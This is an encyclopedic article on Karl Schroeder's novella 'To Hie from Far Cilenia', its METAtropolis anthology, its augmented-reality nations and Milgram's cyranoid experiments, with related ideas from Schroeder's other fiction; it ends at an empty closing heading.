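# Karl Schroeder's "To Hie from Far Cilenia" and its augmented-reality nations

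## The novella, its plot and the anthology it was written for

"To Hie from Far Cilenia" is a science fiction novella by the Canadian writer Karl Schroeder. The audiobook company Audible first released it in October 2008, as the last of five stories in the audio anthology *METAtropolis*. Its hero, a Ukrainian nuclear inspector named Gennady Malianov, searches for stolen plutonium and discovers societies that exist as computer-generated layers over the ordinary world. These virtual nations have their own members, economies and rules but no exclusive territory, and people enter them by putting on glasses.

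Augmented reality adds computer-generated images and sounds to what a person sees and hears of the physical world. Someone walking to the bus in augmented-reality glasses might see a green arrow on the pavement that nobody without the glasses can see. An overlay is a layer of these images and sounds shared by everyone who has chosen to see it. If a thousand people choose an overlay that shows the bus shelter as a Victorian railway station, they all see the same station on the same corner.

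An alternate reality game (ARG) lays a fictional world over real places and daily life, without the need for glasses. *World Without Oil*, which the game designer Jane McGonigal and associates launched in 2007, asked players to live as though a fuel shortage had begun, and opened with a bulletin on petrol prices in the style of ordinary news. Ben Vershbow, writing on the day of the launch, joked about already breaking the convention behind all ARGs, "this is not a game", which means that everyone involved treats the fiction as fact. In his novella, Schroeder combines that convention with augmented-reality glasses and imagines that some players never stop playing.

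### How METAtropolis was made

In early 2008, Audible asked the novelist John Scalzi to put together an audiobook anthology. Actors had already performed his novels, but he had never written directly for audio. In the introduction to the print edition, Scalzi explains that he wanted a small group to build a world together before writing their stories, because he thought writers would fit a world they had helped to make. In the usual anthology, an editor hands out a theme and the writers work alone, which he thought sometimes matched authors with ideas that did not suit them. His model was *Medea: Harlan's World*, an earlier shared-world anthology edited by Harlan Ellison.

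The group was Scalzi, Elizabeth Bear, Tobias Buckell, Jay Lake and Schroeder. They brainstormed for weeks before anyone wrote a story, according to an announcement from Audible's Steve Feldberg that the science fiction news site File 770 reprinted.

Schroeder started the conversation by proposing "future cities". As Scalzi tells it, the idea was that cities might come to form an "interstitial nation" in the gaps between existing nations, not that they would become gleaming towers or medieval city-states with better technology. People in a future Detroit or Portland might have more in common with people in Hong Kong or Johannesburg than with those just down the road, and the question was what would happen if they acted on it.

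The resulting world is a near future in which the governments of North America have failed to cope with climate change, dwindling oil and economic collapse. The Frumious Consortium's *METAtropolis edited by John Scalzi* (2025) describes the United States as having receded rather than vanished, leaving people in spaces that the state can disrupt but no longer fill. Power has passed to the cities. Jonathan Ball's review, *Metatropolis (editor John Scalzi)*, compares them to the city-states of ancient Greece, some hyper-capitalist and policed by a multinational firm, others run by anarchist collectives with advanced green technology. The old suburbs and the countryside have become "the Wilds". Some towns aim at a "zero footprint", meaning no net damage to the environment. One of them, Scalzi's New St. Louis, has farms stacked inside tall buildings and genetically engineered pigs whose waste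 has industrial uses. The cities also deal directly with one another. By the end of the book, as Gizmodo's *Metatropolis Is The Best Kind Of Urban Renewal* notes, they have a loose confederation that reaches as far as Shanghai and lets people travel between its members.

Four of the five stories are set in places with a physical location. Lake writes about Cascadiopolis, a hidden settlement in the forests of the Pacific Northwest. Buckell and Bear both write about Detroit, where activists take over abandoned buildings. Scalzi writes about a slacker in New St. Louis who must accept a job or face exile. Most of the conflict in these stories comes from people trying to enter, take over or demolish these places.

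Ball calls the novella "the odd story out" because its city has no location, and notes that the environmental politics of the other four stories recede in it. Green Man Review's *John Scalzi’s METAtropolis* admires the story but finds one possible fault, which is that Schroeder skips the evolved city and goes straight to new kinds of nation. The novella does stand apart from the rest of the finished anthology, but it looks like the most faithful of the five to the original proposal, since Schroeder had suggested to the group something very close to a nation whose citizens are scattered among other people's cities. He was still unsure how the story would be received. In *First reviews of Metatropolis are highly favourable*, a post on his own website, he admitted that it was "more than a bit strange" and guessed that it worked because the other pieces anchored the world.

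### Schroeder and Gennady Malianov

Schroeder was born in Manitoba in 1962 and lives in Toronto. He has published about a dozen novels, and *Ventus* (2000) was the first he wrote alone. He also works as a foresight consultant, helping organisations think through possible futures, and earned a master's degree in the subject in 2011, three years after the novella came out.

Gennady Malianov appears in six of Schroeder's stories. He is a nuclear engineer from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, who does freelance inspections and has loose ties to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He is good at the work because he notices small things. The Kirkus review of *Laika's Ghost*, the collected stories, mentions patterns of deterioration, minor irregularities and human mistakes. He is also painfully shy. According to FriesenPress, the book's publisher, he would sooner camp in the ruins of Chornobyl "than talk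 to another human being". Schroeder calls him an "anti-James Bond".

The cycle began in 1999 with "The Dragon of Pripyat", in which an extortionist threatens to break open the concrete shell around the Chornobyl reactor. In "Alexander's Road" (2005), Gennady goes to Azerbaijan to look for missing hydrogen bombs. "To Hie from Far Cilenia" came third, followed by "Deodand" (2010), about a killer robot in Vancouver that refuses to kill; "Laika's Ghost" (2010), about a young American on the run who says he has seen a pyramid on Mars; and "Kheldyu" (2014), about a carbon-capture tower in Siberia.

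Schroeder thinks the Gennady stories should be read together, though each can be read alone. When the critic Paul Kincaid read "Laika's Ghost" in 2012 as a sign of science fiction's growing pessimism, Schroeder called this a clumsy misreading. He said the stories form a continuum and show a world that is "shifting gears" rather than worn out. In his view, the old powers may be exhausted but new forces are at work, and "To Hie from Far Cilenia" is the story that shows them most thoroughly. He described Gennady as a realist, neither an optimist nor a nihilist. The novella depends on this realism. Gennady has spent his career dealing with what the twentieth century left behind, and he is one of the last people who would put on a pair of glasses to join a new society.

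### The plot

The story opens with a smaller case, in which Gennady is tracking down some stolen radioactive reindeer, according to *A review by kynan* on the reader site StoryGraph. He soon gets caught up in a second case that seems similar, when a man from Interpol hires him to find a stolen cache of plutonium. The summary in Fantastic Fiction's *To Hie from Far Cilenia* describes this as ordinary business for him, except that every sign points to "a place that doesn't exist".

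A woman joins Gennady in the search because her son has disappeared into what FriesenPress calls "an alternate universe of Steampunk computer games". Steampunk is a style of fiction and dress that imagines advanced machines in a Victorian world of brass and steam. Her reasons for going in are quite different from Gennady's, but they have to look in the same places.

A captured minor member of the smuggling ring gives the pair information that sends them to look for the plutonium inside alternate reality games. The reviewer in Steelypips' *Scalzi, John (ed.): METAtropolis (audio)* (2009) found this one of the weaker parts of the plot and never understood why the investigators trusted the source.

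The hunt then turns into an exploration, as Gennady and the woman put on the glasses and begin to play. Much of the novella is about how the games work and what sort of people live in them. Some have come for fun, others for different reasons. Kat Hooper, one of two reviewers in Fantasy Literature's *METAtropolis edited by John Scalzi*, gives the example of people who never got over steampunk and still want to wear paisley and carry pocket watches. Steelypips complains that nobody looks for the plutonium, or for the son, in any systematic way, and that the two seem to wander about hoping. That seems a fair criticism of the detective plot, but the wandering is also how Schroeder gets his readers from a costume game to something that can pass for a country.

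Oversatch, an augmented-reality city, lies beyond the costumes, along with places such as Sanotica and Cilenia, the far country of the title. Gizmodo describes these as fictional countries that replace the real world for the people in them, rather than just decorating it. They have politics, economies and shifting maps, and there are hints of further worlds inside them. Gennady also meets cyranoids, people who speak and act as a distant "rider" directs.

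Some of what he finds physically exists. The overlay shows doors and passages where a passer-by would see only a wall, and the reviewer at Call to Reason explains that these are real trick doors with concealed mechanisms. The glasses show the right people hiding places that are already there.

One of the characters gives Gennady an argument for taking these augmented-reality nations seriously, in a passage that kynan quotes at length. If a whole city were filmed at one year per second, the character suggests, it would look like a whirlpool with people going round in it. They cannot feel the current because it changes too slowly for them to notice or control. "Cities and countries are frozen sets of relationships", the character says, as if somebody had taken the map of who knows whom on a social network and built it in steel and stone. The speaker wants this to show that people who can redraw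 the map of their relationships at will can have a country without the steel and stone. The argument does more to loosen the reader's idea of a city than to prove that conclusion, since residents of Oversatch still need shelter and somewhere to sleep.

The trail leads far from the reindeer, to the middle of the ocean and then to what Green Man Review calls "a steampunk Atlantis". Most reviewers don't reveal the ending or what happens to the missing son. Call to Reason does reveal the part about the plutonium. However many layers of fiction the smugglers wrap around it, it remains a lump of metal in the physical world that somebody has to carry.

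The reviewer thinks that this undermines the premise, because a virtual world that cannot hide a physical object seems little more than a secure communications network. But the plot needs the plutonium to be real. If the virtual nations dealt only in imaginary goods, no police force would care about them and nobody would have called Gennady. The stolen plutonium is real in both worlds, which gives Gennady, who trusts his instruments, a reason to keep exploring a place he does not believe in.

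### Publication history

Audible released *METAtropolis* as a download on 21 October 2008, with a different narrator for each of its five stories. Three of the narrators were actors from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Stefan Rudnicki, a veteran audiobook reader, narrated Schroeder's novella, as ComicMix's *Stars Come out to Read 'Metatropolis'* had reported before the release. The authors wrote the stories for audio, but the reviewer for Tor.com (now Reactor) regretted that none of them took particular advantage of it and predicted that the book would read exactly the same in print.

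In 2009 Brilliance Audio released *METAtropolis*, which runs about nine hours, on CD, and Subterranean Press published a limited hardcover. Tor followed with a trade hardcover in 2010 and a paperback in 2013. The anthology was nominated for a Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. Three more volumes followed between 2010 and 2014. Schroeder contributed to two of them, and his story "Deodand" first appeared in the 2010 volume, *METAtropolis: Cascadia*.

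The novella was also published outside the anthology, both on its own and in *Twenty-First Century Science Fiction* (Tor, 2013), a large selection of recent stories chosen by David Hartwell and Patrick Nielsen Hayden.

The latest printing puts the novella among Gennady's other cases. In June 2025 Schroeder announced a book of the complete cycle in his newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*, and thanked his paying subscribers for making it possible to publish it independently. According to Past Forward's listing, *Laika's Ghost* appeared on 13 May 2026 as a 240-page hardcover. It brings all six stories together for the first time, inside what FriesenPress calls "a larger, chronological framework" covering Gennady's life and career. The framework seems to be more than a few linking pages, because Kirkus Reviews treats the book as a novel and describes how Gennady came to the work after a violent clash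 at his university and a chance meeting with international investigators. The book thus gives readers a history for Gennady, who was new to most of the novella's listeners in 2008.

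## How the story's virtual nations work

Oversatch is the novella's main example of a virtual nation. Its residents live in ordinary places such as Stockholm and use the same stairs and crossings as their neighbours, but they see a different city.

### What the glasses change

According to Ball, the glasses can lay partial or complete images over the visible world. A partial image might be a name floating above someone's head, while a complete one can replace the whole front of a building. Suppose two neighbours in Stockholm leave by the same door and walk into the same rain, but only one of them is wearing the glasses. The neighbour without them sees a street of phone shops. The one wearing them sees a gaslit avenue, where the phone shop is an apothecary and a stranger, also wearing glasses, greets her by a title.

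The avenue counts as a city because other people see it too. Thousands of wearers see the same apothecary, rather than each having a private one as decoration, so they can arrange to meet there, agree on prices and gossip about the owner. Ball thought that the online worlds *Second Life* and *World of Warcraft* had already shown such a city to be viable, "if bizarre". Players of those games sit at a screen, but a resident of Oversatch is physically present, so she can carry a parcel across town or open one of the story's trick doors, and she still has to eat.

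### From game to job

Schroeder uses alternate reality games as the way into his virtual nations, as Green Man Review notes, and joining a game takes much less commitment than emigrating. The woman on the staircase might put on the glasses for one evening, choose a costume and a name, and agree to take a letter across town for another player. A few months later, she might have regular errands and a reputation for being on time. The errands become a job once somebody pays her in anything she can exchange for dinner, and the game also becomes her home once she would lose most of her friends by leaving it.

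She may not notice when this happens. The rule that "this is not a game" is a pretence at first and gradually becomes true. Because it applies from the first day, nobody has any reason to announce that the fiction has stopped.

At least one character in the novella speaks of Oversatch much as an academic might speak of a university. Convene (2010), a publication for conference organisers, quoted a passage in which an Oversatch resident, physically in Stockholm, talks about attending a symposium in São Paulo. "Oversatch has been sponsoring me to attend conferences", the resident says. The symposium is an international meeting on vanishing rain forest cultures and has nothing to do with costumes or quests.

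### Food, rent and pay

Residents of a virtual nation still need someone to cook real food, even if an overlay makes their porridge look like a banquet. They could pay for it by keeping ordinary jobs, or by working for the nation in return for payment that ordinary shops accept. They could also buy from one another in the nation's own money. This last option would do the most to make them independent, because each cook, tailor or landlord who joins gives them one less expense to pay in ordinary money.

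The Frumious Consortium objects that the technologies in *METAtropolis* need a much larger industrial base than the small communities in the stories could support. For example, a few thousand people scattered across other people's cities could mend the glasses and write software for them, but they could hardly make the chips.

The sponsored conference trips are the best clue to what Oversatch gets from its members. It pays for a resident to attend and gains the resident's new knowledge and contacts. Oversatch must therefore have funds and some way of deciding how to spend them, but the resident does not mention where the funds come from or who chose the symposium. Schroeder returned to the problem in an interview about his later novel *Stealing Worlds*. According to Markwell's summary in *Karl Schroeder*, the conversation turned to the need to ground all measures of wealth in the real world.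 By that standard, Oversatch's money is worth the porridge, rooms and hours of work that people will give for it.

### Worlds inside worlds

Oversatch is not the last stop, and Cilenia seems to lie deeper still.

Nesting hides a world because people can see an overlay only if they have chosen it, and they can choose it only if they know it exists. If the entrance to one overlay is inside another, a newcomer has to join the outer world before she can hear about the inner one. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred at each level learns of the next. A game with a million players then leads to a city of ten thousand, and the city to a society of a hundred. A detective who has never played starts outside all of them and has to earn each invitation from people who know her only by how she behaves in their world, which takes time and makes an impatient stranger stand out.

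The same arithmetic limits how deep a nation can go. A society of a hundred people can produce little for itself, so it has to get its goods and recruits from the larger world around it. Each exchange gives outsiders another chance to notice it.

### Cyranoids and their riders

From Stockholm, the resident "was riding a local cyranoid" in Brazil, directing someone who attended the symposium in person. The cyranoid sat in a small English-language session with about ten other people, some of whom the resident already knew, and passed as a postdoctoral researcher from Brasília. Oversatch thus had a participant on another continent without needing a flight or a visa. Convene cheerfully advised its readers to start planning programmes for cyranoids at their own meetings.

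The word "cyranoid" comes from Stanley Milgram, the American social psychologist famous for his obedience experiments in the 1960s. Holmes and Pick (2019), in *Voices off*, trace the idea to a class on mass media that Milgram taught in New York in autumn 1977. He took the name from *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which an eloquent man with an enormous nose gives a handsome, tongue-tied soldier the words to woo the woman they both love. Milgram's students used a small radio and earphones to see whether one person could hold a conversation in another's words. He found the technique "spectacularly effective". One student compared the cyranoid to a musical instrument that somebody else was playing.

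The technique depends on speech shadowing, or repeating what one hears almost as one hears it. *The Body That Speaks* reports that with practice, people can do this about a quarter of a second behind the speaker, roughly the length of a syllable. In 1981 Milgram began trying the technique on people who did not know about the radio. Holmes and Pick describe a recording in which a woman repeats his words in a clipped, slow and oddly syncopated voice, unlike her own. The strangers talking to her show no sign that anything is wrong. Milgram called this the cyranic illusion.

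Corti (2015) recounts two of these pilot studies in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*. In one, 20 people talked to adults who were repeating Milgram's words, and none agreed afterwards that their partner had been relaying radio messages. In the other, Milgram spoke through boys of 11 and 12 while groups of teachers interviewed them, and the teachers believed they had met an unusually bright child. Milgram died in December 1984 without publishing the work.

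Thirty years later, Corti and Gillespie repeated both pilots with proper comparison groups in *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* (2014). In their first study, 40 adults each had a ten-minute conversation with a 26-year-old man. He spoke for himself with half of them and repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in the next room with the other half. Nobody in either group thought he was repeating radio messages. Of the 20 people who heard him speak for himself, 19 agreed that he was speaking his own thoughts, as did 17 of the 20 who spoke to him as a cyranoid.

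The second study used a 12-year-old boy and a 37-year-old professor. Seventy-two adults, in 16 panels, spent 20 minutes interviewing someone called "Stanley" about science, literature and politics. Each panel met either the boy or the professor, speaking either his own words or the other's. Independent raters who did not know which version they were reading then scored the questions and answers from 1 to 5.

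| Whose words | Whose body | Words per turn | Difficulty of questions | Sophistication of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | 72 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Professor | Boy | 17 | 2.63 | 2.74 |
| Boy | Professor | 15 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Boy | Boy | 13 | 2.04 | 1.70 |

The illusion held even with this mismatch. One person in each group of 18 suspected a radio, including in the two groups where there was none. But the body still affected the conversations. The professor said far less when he spoke through the boy, and the panels asked a man harder questions than they asked a child.

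Raters scored the panel members' written impressions from −1 to +1 for how intelligent "Stanley" seemed. The boy's answers seemed clever when he spoke them himself (0.68) but dull when the professor spoke them (−0.37). The professor's answers scored 0.94 when the boy spoke them and 0.77 when the professor did, a difference small enough to be chance.

These results make the São Paulo scene fairly believable, since a conference session full of strangers is close to the laboratory conditions. Discover's *Cyranoids* notes that the volunteers had never met either the person speaking or the person supplying the words, and raises the question of whether friends and family would be as easy to fool. The resident's acquaintances would see only an unfamiliar Brazilian, but an old friend of the cyranoid would be more likely to notice something wrong. The fictional version is also more ambitious than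 Milgram's, since riders in the novella direct gestures as well as words.

The novella also presents being ridden as good for the cyranoid. According to the review at Steelypips, the people who are supposed to benefit are those who are autistic and those who are young, unskilled, uneducated and alone. Someone who has never held a job, for example, could walk into an office with an experienced person telling her what to say, earn some money and learn how such conversations go. The British Psychological Society has similarly suggested that someone could face an intimidating situation in person while somebody else supplies the words.

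After listening to the whole story, the Steelypips reviewer still "would have liked to hear much more before accepting that conclusion". The experiments support only a small part of the conclusion. They show that a boy can impress a panel of adults when a professor feeds him the words. They did not test whether he learned anything from this or would do better alone the next time.

The São Paulo scene doesn't help much either, because the rider is the one telling it. The resident got to attend a conference, but says only that the cyranoid was local and was posing as a postdoc. The reader doesn't learn what the job paid or whether the cyranoid could refuse to repeat a sentence. If somebody at the symposium had checked the false credentials, the cyranoid would have had to explain them while the rider was safe in Stockholm. People who are young, poor and alone also have little power to bargain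 over that risk. The objection seems right. The scene makes a good case that riding is useful to riders, but a convincing case that it is good for the people being ridden would have to come from those people.

### Government without territory

Reviewers of the novella do not mention courts or elections in its virtual nations, so most of what follows is an inference from how an overlay works.

The people who run an overlay have great power over its members because they decide what everyone sees. If they remove a door from the picture, most residents will never find it again. Schroeder himself favors more open government. In *METAtropolis and the future of cities* (2010), he complained that the leadership of nations was "pretty much restricted to the moneyed elites", whereas in many cities anybody could become mayor. An overlay could have a mayor too, but only if the people who control the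 software agreed to obey one.

Expulsion is the obvious punishment. Scalzi's New St. Louis, in the same anthology, needs a wall to keep outsiders out, but Oversatch could exile someone by cutting off the overlay, leaving them where they stood, in an ordinary Stockholm street. This would frighten a resident whose friends and income were all inside, but it would do little to a thief who had already sold the goods. To recover the goods, Oversatch would have to use force, which Swedish law would treat as a crime, or call the Swedish police.

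Disputes between honest members are difficult too. Software can release a payment when a parcel arrives, but somebody has to confirm that it arrived with its contents intact. In Markwell's summary, he and Schroeder discussed whether trust based on mathematics and code can make up for gaps in the social contract, with reputation as a partial solution. Reputation works best among people who expect to deal with each other again, and less well against someone who can return under a new name or through a new cyranoid.

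A resident can leave by taking off the glasses, which is physically easier than leaving any ordinary country. A weekend player who leaves loses a hobby, but a full resident may lose her work, her savings in the nation's money and everyone who knows her by the name she uses there. It is also hard for people outside to reach someone inside. In the story, a mother whose son is missing cannot simply go to a border and ask for him, so she joins the games herself to look for him.

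Sweden still supplies the roads, water, hospitals and the electricity that runs the glasses. The Frumious Consortium thinks that real states are far more tenacious than the anthology allows, and Oversatch depends on those states lasting. It can decide who belongs, what work they do and whom they trust, but its members rely on another country for physical safety. In this respect it is more like a guild or a religious order than a state, although people have sometimes been more loyal to those than to their kings.

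### What the police cannot see

This dependence on other people's countries helps smugglers. Police usually look for a gang through its meeting places, messages and money. In a virtual nation, the gang can meet in a room behind a door that looks like a wall, communicate through signs that only players see, and pay in a currency that no bank handles. If officers arrest the person who comes to meet the buyer, they may have caught a cyranoid who has a rider in another country and never knew that rider's name.

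The couriers may know even less. Ball describes a Tobias Buckell story in the same anthology in which freelancers do tiny tasks, such as carrying a backpack three blocks on the way to work, without knowing what larger project they are part of. A game is ideal for handing out such tasks because players expect to carry mysterious packages for strangers. A courier could carry stolen plutonium across a city believing it was a prop, and anyone who questioned him would learn only about the quest he thought he was on.

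Radiation detectors can find badly shielded plutonium whatever people nearby believe about it, but an investigator has to know which part of the world to search. To work that out, he has to understand what the players think they are doing, and the surest way to do that is to become one of them. This is awkward for police officers, who would have to spend months running errands in costume before anyone trusted them, and even more awkward for someone as shy as Gennady.

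## The same ideas in Schroeder's other fiction

In Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), published three years before the novella, several societies live in separate realities on the same ground. The novel takes place a few hundred years from now on Teven Coronal, a ring-shaped artificial world in the outer solar system.

### Lady of Mazes

Life on Teven Coronal depends on "inscape", which SFFWorld's *Lady of Mazes by Karl Schroeder* describes as a mixture of virtual reality and networking that lets people alter their surroundings however they like. Everyone goes about with a "society" of holographic friends and relations, who may be physically far away. Someone too busy to talk can send an "anima", a copy of their own personality, which may end up talking to someone else's anima.

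The residents keep their cultures apart by limiting technology. Each community, or "manifold", has "tech locks" that keep out the machines it does not want, along with the people who use them. The Raven people live among talking animals and trees but have no robots. The heroine, Livia Kodaly, is a diplomat from Westerhaven, a more cosmopolitan manifold. She is visiting Raven when forbidden machines start to appear there. An outside power called 3340 is breaking down the locks and forcing everyone into a single culture.

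Schroeder's reason for the locks is that "technology is legislation". In a 2014 interview published by *Lightspeed*, he explained that introducing a technology has the same effect as passing a law to change society. For example, once most households have a car, shops move to the edge of town, and people who cannot drive lose easy access to them, even though no parliament voted for this. In the novel, people therefore have a legal right to decide which technologies may operate around them.

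He has since suggested that people could still face this choice after invention ends. In a 2022 talk, transcribed in OODA Loop's *Matt Devost and Karl Schroeder Discuss The Future of Exponential Innovation* (2023), he imagined software that designs any device on request, much as image generators make pictures. Technology would then stop advancing, because people could already have whatever device they needed. He calls this the "Technological Maximum" and returned to it in his newsletter in March 2025. If he is right, a society at that point would have little left to invent but would still have to decide what to allow, as is the case on Teven Coronal.

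Ursula Pflug, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, thought Schroeder had not examined the locks closely enough. Residents can pick the manifold they like best, but the founders decided which manifolds there would be, which is a much greater power. Her objection applies equally to the people who run the overlay in Oversatch.

When Schroeder brought the idea into the near future in 2008, he kept different societies in the same physical space but removed the locks. Two people can still stand on one Stockholm corner in different societies, but their glasses change only what they see and hear. Oversatch cannot stop a bus or silence a neighbour's drill. Its residents can also take the glasses off, whereas few people on Teven Coronal ever experience the world without inscape. Pflug mentions a system crash in Livia's childhood after which most of the survivors died or lost hope, because they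 could not grasp that a thunderstorm or a lack of food was real. Oversatch also has no animas, so a resident who wants to be in two places has to direct a cyranoid, a physical person who may have their own opinions.

Schroeder's work for the Canadian army helped turn him towards the near future. In 2005 he wrote *Crisis in Zefra*, a story that dramatised the army's studies of future conflict. In io9's *Karl Schroeder Talks About Futurism vs. Science Fiction*, he said that the smartphone was the best defence against nearly every new weapon in the story, because crowds could use it to organise themselves. The residents of Oversatch have much the same advantage.

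### "Deodand" and the personhood of nature

Schroeder introduced his idea of the deodand in the Gennady story "Deodand". In a talk transcribed by OODA Loop, he uses the word for an artificial intelligence that believes it is a part of nature, such as a river or a family of whales, and defends it. In old English law, a deodand was an object, such as a runaway cart, that its owner had to give up to the Crown because it had killed somebody. The story appears in the audio anthology *METAtropolis: Cascadia*, which won an Audie Award in 2012. In his posts about *METAtropolis*, Schroeder recommends the recording for the "gonzo faux-Russian accent" of its reader, the *Star Trek* actor Jonathan Frakes.

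The idea starts from company law. A corporation can own property and sue people although it isn't a human being, and Schroeder sees no reason why a river should not do the same. Some rivers are already legal persons, and he gives the Magpie River in Quebec as an example. The next step would be to attach an artificial intelligence that takes itself to be the river and monitors the river's condition through sensors. It would also need an income. In the *Lightspeed* interview, Schroeder pointed out that the wetlands around Toronto clean water that would otherwise need treatment plants costing billions of dollars. If the wetlands had a corporation and a digital wallet, they could charge for this service and use the money to hire lawyers.

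A deodand would change who takes part in a decision. When a company wants to build a dam today, people argue about the river, and some may argue on its behalf. With a deodand, the company would have to negotiate with the river's own representative, which could refuse the offer, ask for a smaller dam or take the company to court.

Whether the deodand really represents the river is harder to settle. Schroeder had worried about this since *Ventus* (2000), where he asked whether an artificial intelligence that thinks about the world is "your own hand in the puppet" or something independent. He calls the independent kind "thalience". A deodand that only repeated its programmers' opinions would give them an extra vote, but real independence has its own dangers. In *Ventus*, the system that manages a planet's ecology fails to recognise the human colonists when they arrive and reduces them to Stone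 Age conditions.

Even a faithful deodand would have to decide what its client wants. If it tried to please every wolf in a forest, the wolves would eat all the deer and then starve. Schroeder would let each part of nature do as it likes until it threatens the larger system it belongs to, so the wolves could hunt but not ruin the forest. Somebody would still have to decide where the forest ends and how many deer are enough, and Schroeder accepts that those choices will always be partly political.

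### "Degrees of Freedom"

People making a decision together also have to understand one another, a problem Schroeder took up in "Degrees of Freedom", his story for the 2014 anthology *Hieroglyph*. The story is set in Haida Gwaii, the Haida people's home islands off British Columbia. Schroeder (2020) describes its separatist Haida nation, whose new methods of governing make the existing national and provincial governments obsolete. Unlike Oversatch, this nation has land, so its new technology only has to help people make decisions together.

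One of its tools is a website called wegetit. A user who writes about "liberal" policies must first say what "liberal" means to them. Other users may agree with that definition or say nothing, but they cannot argue with it. Over time, people who share definitions find one another, and their discussions feed into forums that draft policy. Schroeder believes that much of the anger on social media comes from people using the same word for different things. A group called Queerious Labs built a simple working version of wegetit in 2020.

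Wegetit would help most in quarrels over what words mean. A fishing company and a Haida council might agree on what "overfishing" means and still want the same fish. Schroeder claims only that people who agree on what they are talking about can make progress together even if their politics differ. He also said of his story that there would never be a "Facebook of governments", meaning one solution that suits everybody.

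Schroeder's novel *Lockstep* (2014) describes another way to reach a decision. One delegate has never run for office. The system gives her authority because she always votes as millions of other people do, which saves them the trouble of voting. This works well until she changes her mind. The *Lightspeed* interview does not cover how quickly her followers could take their votes back.

### Sura Neelin goes into the games

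*Stealing Worlds* (2019) brings most of these ideas together. Sura Neelin lives in an America where machines have taken many of the jobs and cameras record nearly everyone. She is an expert burglar who is poor and in debt. According to a reader on the novel's Goodreads page, she breaks into houses, records the design of something she likes and prints a copy at home, so her victims lose nothing.

In *Stealing Worlds*, somebody then murders her father, an environmental activist working in Peru, and comes after her. She breaks into her old family home, takes a package from behind a wall and becomes "Britt", an identity her father had prepared for her (Switzer, 2020). A bounty hunter named Jay soon catches her anyway, but he changes his mind and lets her escape.

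A woman called Compass then shows her how to hide in the larpworlds, live-action role-playing games that players run as overlays on the real world. One of them, Rivet Couture, is set in an alternative history where the American Revolution never happened and European settlers never took the lands west of the Adirondacks. Its players are diplomats, spies, traders and smugglers. Sura's best-known character there is Countess Vesta, a steampunk aristocrat.

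She earns money in the games by playing minor characters, such as the innkeeper or guard whom other players expect to meet, and she lives with Compass. The games hide her unusually well because, according to Macmillan's *Stealing Worlds*, the people who build them also program the surveillance networks.

In time she gathers a crew that takes on mysterious paid assignments inside the games. Weimer (2019), in *The Deeper You Go, the Bigger the Worlds Get*, notes that her confidence grows through play. People come to know and rely on her as Countess Vesta, and she learns to ask them for help and to give it when they ask. She ends up leading the kind of community she had joined to hide.

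### How errands become an economy

Schroeder's favourite example is a courier. Someone going downtown opens an app to ask if there is anything to deliver, and it directs her to an opaque white briefcase chained to a bicycle rack. When she says she might take it, an electric current turns the case transparent to show what is inside. If she accepts, the lock opens, and after that only the recipient can open the case. In the game, the same briefcase might be a diplomatic pouch, and the courier a countess who gains prestige by delivering it. She has done useful work without being paid. In the 2022 talk, Schroeder said he had worked with a design company that had built the system.

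The transparent case also helps with a danger in the novella's games, where a courier might carry stolen plutonium without knowing it. A player who can see inside might refuse, but a dull metal flask would mean little to most people.

The games need to keep track of real things to turn errands into an economy. The New York Journal of Books review of *Stealing Worlds* explains how the novel does this with a crumpled Coke can. A player scans the can and gives it a digital key that nobody can copy. The can may look like a wallet or a pinwheel in the game, but the virtual object remains tied to that one piece of metal. If somebody puts digital money into the wallet, the real can becomes valuable because nobody can get the money without it.

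The record is kept on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single owner can secretly rewrite it. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin use one to record who has paid whom, and the novel has a currency called Notchcoin. A blockchain can also run a "smart contract", an agreement that takes effect automatically when its conditions are met. Schroeder said in 2014 that a company made of such contracts "will never cheat". The novelist Cory Doctorow, an old friend of Schroeder's, writes in Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder's "Stealing Worlds"* (2019) that some of the automated companies in the novel make money by betting against polluters.

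The ledger can record that a can holds a fortune, but it can't detect physical events, such as somebody crushing the can or copying its label. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and Markwell reports that he and Schroeder discussed it as the central difficulty in making a digital map of reality. Schroeder prefers many such maps that communicate with one another to one official version. Conflicting records in two games of who has the can would at least show that something was wrong, though somebody would still have to check where the can was.

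The larpworlds lead to what Schroeder calls frames. The Science in The Fiction's *Karl Schroeder on Artificial Intelligence and Virtual Reality in 'Stealing Worlds'* describes these as more sophisticated overlay worlds with independent economies. A larpworld might pay Sura for an evening as an innkeeper, but a frame would also have to work out which real meals, rooms and tools its members need and who can supply them. Doctorow describes talking objects that direct themselves to wherever they can do the most good, so that the games distribute goods without a market. If one household uses a drill twice a year, its neighbours could use it on the other days.

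One character defends the system by pointing to Wikipedia, which people wrote without pay because the work was play. This is good evidence that people will work hard without wages, but copying an encyclopaedia costs almost nothing, whereas each extra dinner takes more food and labour. The games need people to do chores such as washing dishes, as well as to play roles such as countess.

In 2014 Schroeder also proposed a currency designed to stop a few players from collecting all the money. When one wallet held too much, a small fraction would go to randomly chosen empty wallets. A rich person could get round this by dividing a fortune among many wallets, and could open many empty ones to collect the redistributed money. Preventing that would require a way to tell which wallets belonged to the same person, which would be a problem in a game whose heroine is living under a false name.

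### Deodands join the bargaining

Late in the novel, according to Schroeder, millions of deodands appear and the natural world announces, in effect, "we'd like to play too". The games can accommodate them because a frame already deals with players through their characters, so the software handles a request for cleaner water in much the same way whether the character represents a person or a river. Sura bargains with the deodands, and Weimer notes that this brings her back to the mystery of her father's death.

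Schroeder says that the deodands' interests "align pretty closely with ours". This is a much happier result than the one in *Ventus*, but also a convenient one. A river's deodand might share people's interest in clean water but also want to reclaim a flood plain where people have built houses. A reader on LibraryThing's *Stealing Worlds* page worried instead that the plan depends on tagging and tracking every bear. The reader thought that people already know well enough what the planet needs, which is mostly to be left alone.

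By the end, the ordinary economy has collapsed and the games have replaced it. Everyone has healthcare, the poor have enough to live on and climate change is reversing. The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer called the book a manifesto and thought the ending would satisfy only readers who accepted its economics. That seems right. The collapse also makes the book's argument easier, because people might turn to the games when they have nothing else. The games would face a harder test if they had to compete with a working economy.

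### What changed after the novella

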